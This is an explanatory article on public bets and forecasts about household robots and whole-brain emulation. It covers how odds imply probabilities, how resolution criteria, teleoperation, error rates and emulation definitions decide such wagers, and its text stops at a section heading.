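# Expert wagers on household robots and whole-brain emulation, and how they are scored

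## What these wagers are and the terms needed to read them

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 that AI would advance more slowly than some of their readers feared. Their post, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven achievements, including a robot that can wash dishes and put them away at close to human speed. They bet that at most one of the seven would happen by the start of 2026 or, at different odds, by the start of 2030. Two readers took the other side, and both Barnett and Besiroglu had conceded by the end of 2023.

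Researchers, economists and forecasters have made bets and public predictions about household robots and about whole-brain emulation, which means running a copy of a particular brain on a computer. Bettors must first agree on what would count as losing. Most of the value of betting comes from that agreement, because it can reveal differences that a long argument about "short timelines" might miss. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed a bet on seven tasks with numerical thresholds in response to a post whose author saw more than a 30% chance that the world had entered the "crunch-time section" before dangerous AI. A bet on crunch time itself could not be settled, because nobody can say on a given day whether it has come. After seeing the list of tasks, the post's author retracted the post and explained that only two of them, a general-knowledge test and a set of programming problems, had seemed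 likely in the future it described. That future had never included robots that handle plates.

After an AI model's scores jumped on MATH, a set of mathematics problems included in his bet, Barnett downloaded the problems and found many of them simple. In a later retrospective, he called his reasoning poor on almost every condition and stood by only the one about a dishwashing robot. He looked closely at the problems only after staking the money, which is some evidence against the idea that betting makes people careful beforehand.

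*Betting*, a page on LessWrong, the discussion site where the offer appeared, gives the usual rule that someone offered a bet should either take it, because they expect it to make money, or change their beliefs until they no longer expect that. The rule has exceptions, because a person may doubt that the other side will pay, and a person who expects catastrophe has little use for winnings that arrive afterwards. So refusing a bet is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems.

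### Four forms of public forecast

Forecasts of robots and emulation mostly reach the public as private bets, dated predictions, questions on forecasting platforms or expert surveys.

A private bet, or wager, is an agreement between named people that one will pay the other depending on a stated future event. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is a good example, though its subject is the economy. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, that US real output per person will rise by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The parties named the government data series that will decide the bet and agreed that a mere rebound from recession doesn't count. They also agreed that only humans count as "persons", in case official statistics ever include AI systems. Such conditions are called resolution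 criteria. The parties also fixed the time of settlement, when someone declares the outcome and the loser pays, and agreed to leave disputes to an arbiter, a neutral person they have not yet chosen.

Such a contract leaves out the bettors' reasoning. Barnett made no apology for this. He said he had offered a bet, not an argument, and he thought people would bet much less if each bet had to come with an essay. The contract also leaves out most of what the bettors believe, since the stakes show only whether each bettor's probability is above or below a single number. The economist Robin Hanson, announcing an even-odds bet on brain emulation with Joshua Fox, wrote that the main benefit would come from more people joining in, until the odds balanced the two sides. A bet between two people cannot produce such odds. The contract also doesn't guarantee payment. MacAskill, Moll and the others set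 no money aside and rely on reputation.

A dated prediction stakes the predictor's reputation but no money. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published a long list of them on January 1, 2018, complaining that pundits bear no responsibility for being wrong and inviting readers to hold him to his dates. He wrote "BY" a year for things he expected by then, "NET" (no earlier than) for things he expected not to happen before then, and "NIML" for "not in my lifetime", which he set at 2050. He gave no probabilities, so "BY 2031" might mean 55% or 95%. There is also no opponent, so the predictor scores his own claims, as Brooks still does in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026).

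Only an early arrival can refute a no-earlier-than date. Brooks gave 2028 as the earliest year for a robot that can help elderly people with several physical tasks. He now thinks it will arrive much later, but his prediction still counts as correct.

A forecasting platform is a website that collects many people's probabilities or trades on a question. On Manifold, where users trade mostly in a play currency called mana, Barnett asked: *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* before 2030? In December 2025 the price was 49%. On Metaculus (2024), where people enter forecasts without trading, a question with nearly the same wording had a forecast of August 2032 as of October 2025, based on 53 forecasters, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. The two forecasts do not quite agree. If a robot has a 50% chance of being developed by August 2032, its chance before 2030 must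 be under 50%, and probably well under.

Platforms record a forecast, its date and how many people contributed to it, which is more than a bet or a blog post offers. They are worse at recording why the forecast changed. A Manifold price also depends on how much mana traders have to spend. One trader commented that they would buy the household-robot question up to 70% if they had infinite mana, and another, also confident, had run out. Because Barnett reserved the right to use his discretion in resolving the question, traders are also partly betting on how he will judge the outcome.

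People also combine the forms. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, a former machine-learning engineer offered $1,000 against $100 that artificial general intelligence would arrive within five years, and took the resolution criteria from a Metaculus question. In *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, Barnett asked Metaculus forecasters about his own private bet on emulation; in 2024, 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance of winning. Manifold users created a similar market on the 2022 offer, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. Traders there still gave the pair an 8% chance in February 2025, more than a year after both had conceded. A concession is a party's admission of defeat, and it settles the debt between the bettors, but the deadline had not passed and the traders were pricing the original terms.

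An expert survey can include people who would never bet. Slashdot's *Almost 40% of domestic tasks could be done by robots within decade* reports one, published in *PLOS One*, in which 65 AI experts in the UK and Japan assessed household work task by task. They expected automation to cut the time people spend on grocery shopping by 60%, but to take over only 28% of care work. Such answers are useful for comparing chores but hard to score, because they estimate amounts of work rather than the probability of an event, and an average doesn't show how far the 65 disagreed. Unlike bettors, the experts owe nothing if the figure turns out wrong. Slashdot notes that forecasters have been promising robots for housework "in the next 10 years" for several decades.

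### Household robots, brain emulations and AGI

For these wagers, a household robot is a machine that does several physical chores in ordinary homes. A robot vacuum does only one, so it does not qualify.

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed the public evidence on six household tasks. They judged laundry folding and tidying closest to real use, with some success in homes the robots had not seen before. Cooking was furthest behind, and no robot had attempted a complete recipe, even for pasta. Roboticists they interviewed estimated that warehouse picking already works more than 99% of the time. A company can arrange a warehouse around its robots and keep it that way, but people at home buy new pans, change the duvet and move the sofa. A home robot should handle such changes without being retrained each time. Speed matters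 less, because a robot can work slowly while its owner is out.

The robotics company 1X already sells a humanoid robot called NEO for about $20,000, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset runs it, according to the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). This remote control by a human is called teleoperation, and anyone writing a robot bet has to decide whether it counts. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes NEO's hands as impressive, with touch sensing and force control, but finds that reliable autonomy is still missing.

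Brooks is harsher, comparing the homes in humanoid videos to movie sets. He has not yet seen a laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter. His standard differs from the one behind the Epoch finding about unfamiliar homes, so the two don't necessarily conflict. A robot can fold shirts in an unfamiliar bedroom without being able to climb the stairs to it. The hard part for a forecaster is guessing how long it takes to get from a good demonstration to a machine people rely on, which Brooks thinks people habitually underestimate.

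With emulation, there is much less to observe. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a whole-brain emulation as a computer model that matches the brain's internal chain of causes at some chosen level of detail, and a simulation as one that matches only the brain's behaviour. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if a user asks about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

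Building a whole-brain emulation first requires a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Scientists have complete connectomes for a tiny roundworm and for the fruit fly. In September, Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented a map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. It covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of single connections is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. People have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

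Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing one neuron at roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, down from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map. At that rate, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace.

A wiring map is also not enough, because it does not show how strongly or how fast neurons respond. Measuring that requires recordings from living brains, and nobody has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time. Even in the roundworm, the figure is about half. Computing power is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Teams have already run heavily simplified simulations near the scale of a human brain on large computer clusters, but these models lack data. Forecasting is harder still because neuroscientists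 do not know which biological details a faithful emulation needs, so nobody can say how much data would be enough.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work humans can do. A working emulation of a human brain, which Hanson calls an "em", would qualify, so two people can bet on whether ems or some other kind of AGI will come first. The definition is loose, and a forecast can shift by decades depending on how people interpret it. After conceding the 2022 bet, Barnett gave median dates of 2025 for AI that scores very highly on college exams and 2047 for AI that radically transforms the human condition, either of which some people would call AGI.

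### Reading the odds

Odds compare the two stakes, and from the stakes a reader can work out how likely a bettor must be to win in order to break even. Let a be the bettor's own stake, b the opponent's stake and p the chance of winning. The bettor wins b with probability p and loses a with probability 1 − p, so the bet breaks even when pb = (1 − p)a. Solving for p gives

p = a / (a + b)

This is the implied probability: one's own stake divided by the sum of both stakes.

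For the 2026 deadline, Barnett and Besiroglu bet $500 against $500 from a reader called Tomás B. At these even odds, each side's implied probability of winning was 500 / (500 + 500), or 50%, so each should want the bet only if it thinks it is more likely than not to win. For 2030, the pair bet $500 against $1,500 from Nathan Helm-Burger, at odds of 3:1. The pair's implied probability was 500 / (500 + 1,500), or 25%, and Helm-Burger's was 1,500 / 2,000, or 75%. In the growth bet, the implied probability for MacAskill's side is 60,000 / 300,000, or 20%, which matches the figure in the parties' contract. The contract gives the odds as 4:1 in one place and 1:4 in another, so it is safer to go by the stakes.

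A bettor's actual belief can lie anywhere above the implied probability. When Barnett took the 2030 bet, he wrote that he expected to lose it. He took it because it was still profitable on average. With a 40% chance of winning, for example, the pair would expect to gain 0.4 × $1,500 = $600 and lose 0.6 × $500 = $300. After looking through the MATH problems, he put his chances at about 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. Those are the break-even points, so by his own estimate neither bet had any expected profit left.

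Much of the dispute in the comments on the 2022 post was about this arithmetic. One commenter objected that the original claim was a 30% chance, and that someone who believes 30% has no reason to accept a bet that is profitable on average only if the probability is above about 70%. Barnett replied that his conditions fell well short of AGI, so someone who gave imminent AGI a 30% chance should give the conditions a considerably higher one. He may be right, but how much higher is a matter of judgment, and the commenter seems right that someone could believe 30% and reasonably decline. The formula also holds only if the loser pays and a dollar in 2030 is worth as much to the winner as a dollar today.

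### People who recur

- Robin Hanson, an economist, has bet that emulations of human brains will come before other kinds of AGI.
- Joshua Fox took the other side of that bet at even odds.
- Matthew Barnett made the 2022 offer with Besiroglu, conceded first, and has a separate bet against Hanson.
- Tamay Besiroglu held out on the 2022 bet for nine months longer than Barnett.
- Rodney Brooks, co-founder of a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, has published and marked his own dated predictions since 2018.

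## Stating what a household robot must do

An implied probability means little until both bettors have the same event in mind, and with household robots that takes a surprising amount of writing. In the 2022 offer, Barnett and Besiroglu gave the dishwashing robot one line in their list of seven achievements and then a dense paragraph of definitions. Together the terms are:

- The robot does the whole job. It washes the dishes, takes them out of an ordinary dishwasher and stacks them in a cabinet without breaking any.
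- It needs less than 120% of the average human time, which the bettors would take from a particular blog post with a time study of dishes.
- Its error rate is below 1% across all full loading-and-unloading tests. An error is anything with a reasonable chance of breaking a dish in an ordinary setting.
- The tests begin from "natural starting setups", which rules out movements that someone has programmed precisely in advance.
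- A credible public video or report demonstrates the ability "to a very high level of confidence". A video is inadmissible if it omits the rate of malfunctions, or if nobody can calculate from it how long the robot takes to unload and stack at least 10 dishes.
- If the bettors disagree, the side betting on fast progress names an example. Barnett and Besiroglu then email the first author of that paper, post or video and ask whether the system meets the conditions.

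Few public criteria for robots are worded this carefully. Readers still found gaps in the wording, but Barnett and Besiroglu conceded because of other items on the list, so nobody had to close the gaps.

### The chore

One reader asked whether the robot or the dishwasher washes the dishes. Taken literally, the one-line version has the robot wash the dishes and then take them out of a dishwasher, which is an odd order. The reader guessed that the dishwasher does the washing and the robot only loads, starts and unloads it. The phrase "loading-and-unloading tests" fits that guess. This reading makes the task much easier, since the robot never has to scrub a pan.

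Another reader described a machine that would do the job but be nothing like a household robot. It had vibrating trays, spinning rubber cones, a big electromagnet to pull out the cutlery, a vertical wind tunnel to separate the dishes, and enough foam padding that nothing would break. It would be too big for a typical kitchen and "almost entirely dumb". The reader compared it to the cranberry harvest, where farmers flood the field and skim off the fruit instead of building careful arms to spot each berry. The objection is fair, because Barnett and Besiroglu wanted a sign of progress in AI, and a bet on a single chore could be settled by changing the equipment, which is how engineers often get around a hard perception problem.

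Barnett's Manifold question, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, requires a robot to do at least five of six kinds of chore: cleaning, laundry, dishwashing, cooking, plant care and pet care. It must also learn the household's routines and respond to spoken and unspoken cues. These requirements rule out single-purpose machines. But because the robot can skip only one kind of chore, one that can't cook must still care for plants and pets, which few buyers would rank above cooking.

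It is also unclear how much of each kind of chore the robot must do. Barnett wrote "complete chores", and his laundry entry includes sorting, ironing and putting clothes away. After the robotics company Figure released a video of its Figure 03 humanoid, one trader thought ironing was the only laundry skill still missing. Another replied that they could tell little about whether the robot could do any of the rest reliably from seeing it "to some degree" in a polished, edited promotional video.

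The psychologist Gary Marcus included cooking in a bet he offered Elon Musk, who had predicted AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 that AI would pass no more than two of five tests in 2029. One test is to work as "a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen", which extends a benchmark from Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak that involves making a cup of coffee. A few days later, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, reported that other backers had raised the pool to $500,000 and that Musk had not replied. The bet therefore remains an offer, and Marcus had left the ground rules to be agreed once Musk accepted. In June 2024 he added that a single system must pass at least three tests for Musk to win.

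The other four tests involve films, novels, computer code and mathematical proofs, so Musk could win without any robot, or lose even if a robot cooked well everywhere. This makes the offer a weak forecast about household robots, though its kitchen test may be the hardest task in any of these wordings.

### The home

A reader of the 2022 offer pointed out that Boston Dynamics, a maker of walking robots, had claimed in 2016 to have a robot that could do this, though more slowly than a person. Barnett answered that the video showed a robot putting one cup from a sink into a dishwasher and one can into a bin. This looked pre-programmed to him, and the company had apparently not reported an error rate. He explained that his clause covers only a robot that does not know in advance where the dishes are or which movements it will need.

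The reader accepted this and suggested that the bettors also explicitly rule out a robot that has trained in the test environment. The clause has no such rule, so a company could rehearse in one kitchen for a month, scatter the plates differently for each take, and honestly describe every starting position as natural. The reader with the wind tunnel listed other kinds of help: particular lighting, a single dishwasher design, laser scans of all the crockery, and a radio tag on every fork.

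Marcus went to the other extreme and specified an arbitrary kitchen. His reason, he told Musk, was that a general-purpose domestic robot needs far more intelligence than a self-driving car, because roads are built much alike from town to town while every home is different and has its own dangers. In *Fortune*, he and Wadhwa changed the wording to "any old random kitchen", which is a different test. A robot that can cook in 95 of every 100 kitchens will probably do well in a random one, but an opponent who may choose any kitchen will choose one of the five where it fails.

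Barnett's Manifold question requires the robot to work in a "variety of residential environments", with pets, doorways, different floor surfaces and "multi-level spaces". The last item seems to include stairs, in which case a wheeled robot that can't climb them would fail even if it could do every chore in a flat.

### The person at the controls

*Is the Tech Really Ready For a Home Android* (2025), an essay on the launch of 1X's NEO, distinguishes three ways a robot can perform a task. The robot can work autonomously, choosing its movements based on what its sensors detect. It can repeat a fixed sequence, as on a factory floor. Or a person can teleoperate it, wholly or in part.

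Barnett and Besiroglu's dishwashing clause rules out a robot that follows a fixed sequence, but it doesn't rule out a human operator. Someone skilled enough to control a robot's hands from a headset at nearly normal speed could arguably meet every written condition, which would be an absurd way to settle a bet about AI. Perhaps a ban on human operators seemed too obvious to write down in 2022.

It is no longer obvious whether a household robot is doing a chore by itself. 1X describes NEO as working "autonomously by default", but if the robot doesn't know a chore, its owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through, which the company says also helps NEO learn. According to the early reports in the essay, nearly every chore needs an expert, from putting away dishes to folding laundry.

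To qualify for Manifold's *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots*, a robot must operate with no human "in the loop". When 1X opened pre-orders for NEO in October 2025, the question's creator ruled it out as "mostly remote controlled". The ruling seems right, but the word "mostly" doesn't appear in the criteria. If a NEO in 2028 did nine chores out of ten alone and called an operator for the tenth, it would pass under the creator's ruling but might still fail under the written rule.

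Counting instances of human control is probably better than defining it. The parties could agree that any takeover by a person, however brief, makes the attempt a failure, and then judge the robot by whether it stays within the permitted failure rate. Barnett's Manifold question comes close to this by counting as a failure any error that a human would have to fix for the robot to finish the chore. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), which is about changing a baby's diaper, relies only on the word "unassisted", so it is unclear whether a parent may hold the baby still.

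Teleoperation also affects what counts as an unfamiliar home. Once an expert has guided NEO through emptying a particular dishwasher, the robot has trained in that kitchen. Its later successes there are good enough for the owner, but they give a bettor little evidence of how it would perform in a home where it hasn't trained.

### What a 1% error rate demands

Suppose a robot fails each run with probability p, and that one run does not affect the next. Its chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 1%, a tester needs a streak so long that a robot with a 1% failure rate would achieve it less than 5% of the time:

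0.99ⁿ < 0.05

n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

So the tester needs 299 runs without a failure, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495. If one run fails, the requirement rises to 473 runs.

If a person takes ten minutes to load and unload a dishwasher, the clause allows the robot just under twelve, and 299 runs at that pace take about 60 hours. Good robots will also often fail the test. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half of what the clause allows, would complete 299 runs without a failure only about 22% of the time.

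Barnett and Besiroglu did not specify a number of runs. A company that films ten clean runs has a measured error rate of zero, which is below 1%, and its opponents can object only by citing the words "very high level of confidence". Even 50 clean runs would be weak evidence, because a robot that fails 2% of the time has a 36% chance of completing 50 runs without a failure. The parties could have avoided this argument by writing "299 runs, no failures" or "473 runs, at most one failure".

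It is also unclear whether the 1% applies to loads or to dishes. With ten dishes in a load, a 1% error rate per dish means that nearly 10% of loads include an error. To keep errors to 1% of loads, the robot can mishandle only about one dish in a thousand.

The dishwashing clause counts only a risk of breakage as an error. A robot that puts the plates away dirty has made no error, and neither has one that freezes with a bowl in its hand, though freezing would slow it down. The Manifold definition counts anything a human would have to fix, which is closer to what an owner cares about. Barnett allowed a higher error rate there, up to 5%, and 59 runs without an error would show a rate below that with 95% confidence. But he wrote "on average", so a robot could be perfect at four chores, fail one time in four at the fifth, and still qualify. A household that gives its robot five chores a day, each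 with a 5% failure rate, would have to step in on about 23% of days.

This arithmetic assumes that every run is equally hard. If the tester does 299 runs in one kitchen, the result applies only to that kitchen. Estimating a failure rate for homes in general requires sampling homes as well as runs, and none of these wordings specifies a number of homes.

A question with no limit on failures is worse than one whose limit is slightly wrong. Manifold's question about 100,000 humanoids requires a robot to be "capable" of five tasks from a list of fifteen that includes making tea, feeding animals and changing a toddler's diaper. The question's creator set no limit on failures, so a robot that spills every third cup might count as capable of making tea.

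### Speed

A professional who works with robots, commenting on the 2022 offer, called its speed requirement "particularly harsh". With that requirement, the commenter did not expect a dishwashing robot by 2026 or 2030, but would have expected one by 2030 if the requirement were dropped and the system were known in advance.

On Manifold, Barnett allowed 500% of the average human time, so if people average ten minutes for the dishwasher, the robot may take 50. That limit seems sensible for housework, as does 120% for a bet on whether robots have caught up with people. Having no speed requirement is harder to defend, because a robot might spend all day on one load of dishes and a company could play the film at ten times normal speed.

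### Price, sales and units

One trader on Barnett's Manifold question asked "For what price?" and proposed a cap equal to the cost of hiring people for five years. Other traders replied that the criteria contain no cap and that it was too late to add one because people had already bet on that basis. The robot doesn't have to be on sale either. One trader who put the chance of success within a year at about 50% was imagining a single lab robot that costs $1 million to run, with spare parts at $100,000 each.

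Barnett requires independent reviews, testimonials or case studies showing satisfied users in real homes, which one trader took to imply a sale or at least a lease. Another thought it would be enough to rent the robot out or give a few chosen clients access, as long as the users weren't its developers. The million-dollar robot should count if the bettors care about what AI can do, but not if they care about who will do the housework in 2030.

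Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* requires a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. 1X's NEO costs $20,000, so it would narrowly miss the limit. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reports that customers can also pay a $200 deposit and subscribe for $499 a month. Forty monthly payments total $19,960, and the drafter has to decide whether a subscription counts as a price.

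The price requirement is the easy part of the question. Among the factors that make a yes more likely, Metaculus lists that many robots, including humanoids, already cost less than $20,000. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on whether a robot counts as "general-purpose" and can learn from video. Metaculus also lists an April 2026 model from the company Physical Intelligence and "Resolution criteria uncertainties", so some forecasters may be counting on a lenient reading of the criteria.

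A count of robots sold does not measure how well they work, even though it looks more objective than a judgment of skill. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) covers robots sold before 2031 "for performing domestic tasks." That phrase describes the seller's intent, and a humanoid that performs the tasks badly, or with an operator's help, has still been sold for that purpose. Manifold's question about 100,000 humanoids avoids this problem because it also includes a list of tasks and a ban on remote control.

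Musk could earn far more from a robot count than Marcus offered him. Tesla's shareholders approved his pay award on November 6, 2025, with over 75% of votes cast, according to Meridian's *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025). The award has twelve parts, each worth 1% of Tesla's shares, and Musk earns each part by meeting both a target for the company's market value and an operational goal. One goal is to deliver a million robots. If Tesla does so and reaches a market value of $2 trillion, he earns the first part.

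The award barely defines a robot. *Musk's Tesla package pays him billions*, a Reuters analysis in The Standard, gives the definition of a "bot" as "any robot or other physical product with mobility using artificial intelligence". The definition excludes Tesla's own vehicles and doesn't mention chores, homes, autonomy or failure. Fortune (2025) describes the bots as "chiefly humanoid robots". Christian Rokseth, a robotics analyst, told Reuters that investors expect a humanoid, and he called the wording "totally vague".

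On a loose reading of the goal, a robot vacuum with some machine learning in it would qualify. Gene Munster, whose firm invests in Tesla, thinks shareholders would hold Musk to account if they noticed "something goofy". Perhaps they would, but enforcement would then depend on what shareholders tolerate, because the goal's wording is too loose to rule out such a product.

### Proof, and who judges it

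One reader of the 2022 offer could not imagine anyone running all the reliability tests on a dishwashing robot within three and a half years. Another imagined AI experts who could program the robot in a weekend but don't, because they are too busy or their employers fear a photograph of a robot holding a large knife.

These objections are stronger than they sound. A video without a failure rate is inadmissible, so a bet on whether a robot can do the dishes also depends on whether someone tests it and publishes the results. If there is a 40% chance that such a robot exists by the deadline, and a 50% chance that someone then runs and publishes the tests, the clause has only a 20% chance of being met. A lack of published results from the robot companies therefore favours Barnett and Besiroglu.

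Yet admitting ordinary videos would be worse. One Manifold trader noted that Figure could have arranged the tasks in its Figure 03 film, tuned the training to them and done many takes. Viewers often can't learn who was controlling the robot, either. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from robot makers in October 2026 for a statement about autonomy. Three, all from Figure, had a clear one, though viewers still have to take the maker's word for it. One was partly labelled, five had no statement, and 1X's had no captions to check.

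The dishwashing clause makes an odd choice of judge, the first author of the demonstration. Only that person knows how many takes ended in broken plates, but they also have a strong incentive to answer yes, and a company's promotional film may not have a first author. On Manifold, Barnett kept the decision for himself, possibly with advice from experts. Marcus and Brundage's later bet on ten AI tasks, described in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, gave the decision to a panel of judges. A panel takes more effort, but it is the only one of these arrangements in which neither a bettor nor the robot's maker decides alone.

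### The robots of 2025 and 2026

| Wording | Home | Human control | Failures allowed | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwashing clause, 2022 | ordinary dishwasher, natural start | no rule | under 1% | under 120% of human time |
| Barnett's Manifold question | variety of real homes | autonomous | up to 5% | up to 500% of human time |
| Manifold, 100,000 humanoids | no rule | none | no limit | no limit |
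| Marcus's cook | arbitrary kitchen | no rule | "competent" | no limit |
| Tesla pay award | no rule | no rule | no limit | no limit |

NEO meets none of the wordings that require skill. Mielnik wrote in July 2026 that the first robots were due in American homes at the end of the year, and that the use of operators had raised some doubts about privacy. That month 1X showed new hands that screw in light bulbs, assemble Lego and pick grapes. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) gives their positioning accuracy as 0.2 mm but no success rate or speed for any chore. It also cites a *Wired* report that engineers had pre-programmed some of the movements or controlled them remotely in real time. Each NEO that 1X sells would probably still count towards Metaculus' total of humanoids sold for domestic tasks, even if a person operates it remotely.

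Figure has the strongest public evidence. 钟 contrasts NEO with an earlier Figure model, Helix 02, which controlled a robot washing dishes autonomously. In September 2026 Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set robots running a newer model, Helix 2.5, to work there without new training. He posted four hours of video, about eight minutes per home, and describes the robot as working on its own. This answers the objection about rehearsed kitchens better than anything Boston Dynamics showed in 2016.

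The robot's work in 30 homes still would not satisfy the dishwashing clause, because the announcement includes neither a failure rate nor a comparison with human speed. Thirty homes is also a small sample for estimating a failure rate. If the robot had tried one chore in each home and succeeded every time, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. Barnett's Manifold question also requires satisfied users and independent reviews, but the company chose the homes and filmed the work.

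In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and Caltech let a general AI model, GPT Astra, direct a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree. The model picks from a library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place, grasping an object or opening a drawer. It stores images of what it has seen and where, and it can change its plan when a skill fails. Without any training for the kitchen, which was new to the robot, the system collected coffee bags, threw away spoiled milk and juice cartons, and fetched some medicine that was out of view. These two demonstrations cover part of one chore on Barnett's list and show that the method can work, but they are too few to give a failure rate. They also suggest that progress may not come only from companies with large fleets of robots.

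No robot seems close to Marcus's cook, given that Rivière and Denain found none that had even attempted a whole recipe.

Companies have begun to sell robot cleaning as a service instead of selling the robots. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, reports on a San Francisco company that cleans homes with humanoids. The experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) expect wider adoption of home humanoids to take years. A successful service could produce the independent reviews and satisfied users that Barnett asks for on Manifold. It wouldn't help settle a question about the price of a robot or the number sold to households, because the service's customers don't buy the robot.

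Getting the missing evidence for the dishwashing clause mostly requires somebody to decide to collect it. The clause needs 299 runs without a failure, and ten timed dishwasher runs in each of Figure's 30 homes would provide 300 if none failed.

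## Stating what counts as a brain emulation

A bettor can judge whether a robot can empty a dishwasher by watching it and counting the broken plates. Judging a brain emulation also requires checking how it works inside, because it has to produce the animal's behavior through the same mechanisms. A model can match the animal's wiring without matching its behavior, and the reverse is also possible.

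The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Nobody has yet turned that map into a convincing digital worm. In 2004 a team at Hiroshima University described a virtual worm that responded to pokes on its head. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* explains that the team did not know the electrical properties of the connections, so it used machine learning to find values that produced the correct response. The correct response is therefore poor evidence that the values were right.

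Researchers at Janelia, a US research campus, built a virtual fruit fly that walks, flies along complex paths and steers by sight. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes it as the most realistic simulation of a fruit fly so far. Its controller is an artificial neural network that learned to imitate recordings of real flies, not a copy of any fly's brain.

### Simulation and emulation

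Zanichelli and colleagues use a language model trained on a diary as their example of a simulation. As long as the questions stay close to the diary, nobody could tell the model from an emulation, so good imitation proves little. A useful test therefore has to include questions for which the builder had no data.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* compares a weather model with a program that runs Nintendo 64 games on a laptop. The weather model goes wrong after a while because its approximations are coarser than the real atmosphere, whereas the game keeps working because the program recreates the logic of the console's hardware. This comparison makes brain emulation look a little too easy, because engineers designed the console and know which details matter, while the essay says it is an open question how much detail a brain emulation needs.

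For the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that works on brain emulation, what counts as an emulation also depends on its purpose. According to its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the builder's goal determines which functions the model must copy faithfully and which parts the builder may replace. Somebody who wants to upload a person has to preserve memories and feelings that may never show in outward behaviour. If a contract just says "brain emulation", the parties may discover years later that they had different purposes in mind.

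The usual definition also has a loophole. An emulation must match the brain's dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", and the builder chooses that level. A company could pick a very coarse level, match it perfectly and claim success.

### The minimum, and how much of a brain is whole

A minimum standard closes most of that loophole. On the report's website, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, set five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation":

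- It covers approximately all of the brain's neurons.
- An accurate connectome constrains it, down to individual synapses, the contact points between neurons. Random connections, or statistical rules that imitate typical wiring, are not enough.
- It models the diversity of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least "point neurons". A point neuron has no shape: it adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments.
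- It runs on the timescale of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send. Steps of hundreds of milliseconds are too coarse.

The list leaves out learning and neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond), and it sets no test of behaviour. In the preprint, Zanichelli and colleagues do provide scales for behaviour, including how long the model can go on learning and whether it copes with unfamiliar situations. But they warn that a model can meet the minimum without being faithful, since faithfulness is measured separately, by how well the model's predictions match a real brain. A bet on these five requirements alone would be a bet on how a model is built, and a model whose virtual body never moved could win it.

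This is a practical worry. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* compared 12 landmark models and found strong modelling of connections but limited validation of behaviour.

The report also has two thresholds for "whole brain". The threshold is 90% of the animal's neurons in the preprint and 95% of neurons across 95% of brain volume on the website, where the volume requirement is meant to stop a builder from leaving out a large region with few neurons. The timeline from Zanichelli and colleagues dates the preprint to October 2025 and the final report to January 2026, so the stricter threshold is current. A bet that uses it should cite the edition, which Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repository*, label "Version 1".

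Citing the authors would not be enough, because one of them, Schons, also uses a much more demanding standard. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons notes that no official definition exists and proposes a "biologically faithful" emulation. This requires a verified wiring diagram of all neurons, as well as non-neural cells, neurons with several compartments, and interacting chemical signals. The emulation must also grow and prune connections, run in millisecond steps, and have a virtual body. A model could easily qualify as a minimal emulation without meeting most of these requirements.

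A neuron count alone is a nearly worthless criterion. One simplified human-scale simulation ran on about 14,000 graphics processors without reproducing the wiring of any actual human. The scale described in University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* instead rates a model by how fine and complete the measurements behind it are, and whether anyone can update them. A company would find it harder to meet these criteria by renting more computers.

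### How forecasting platforms would decide

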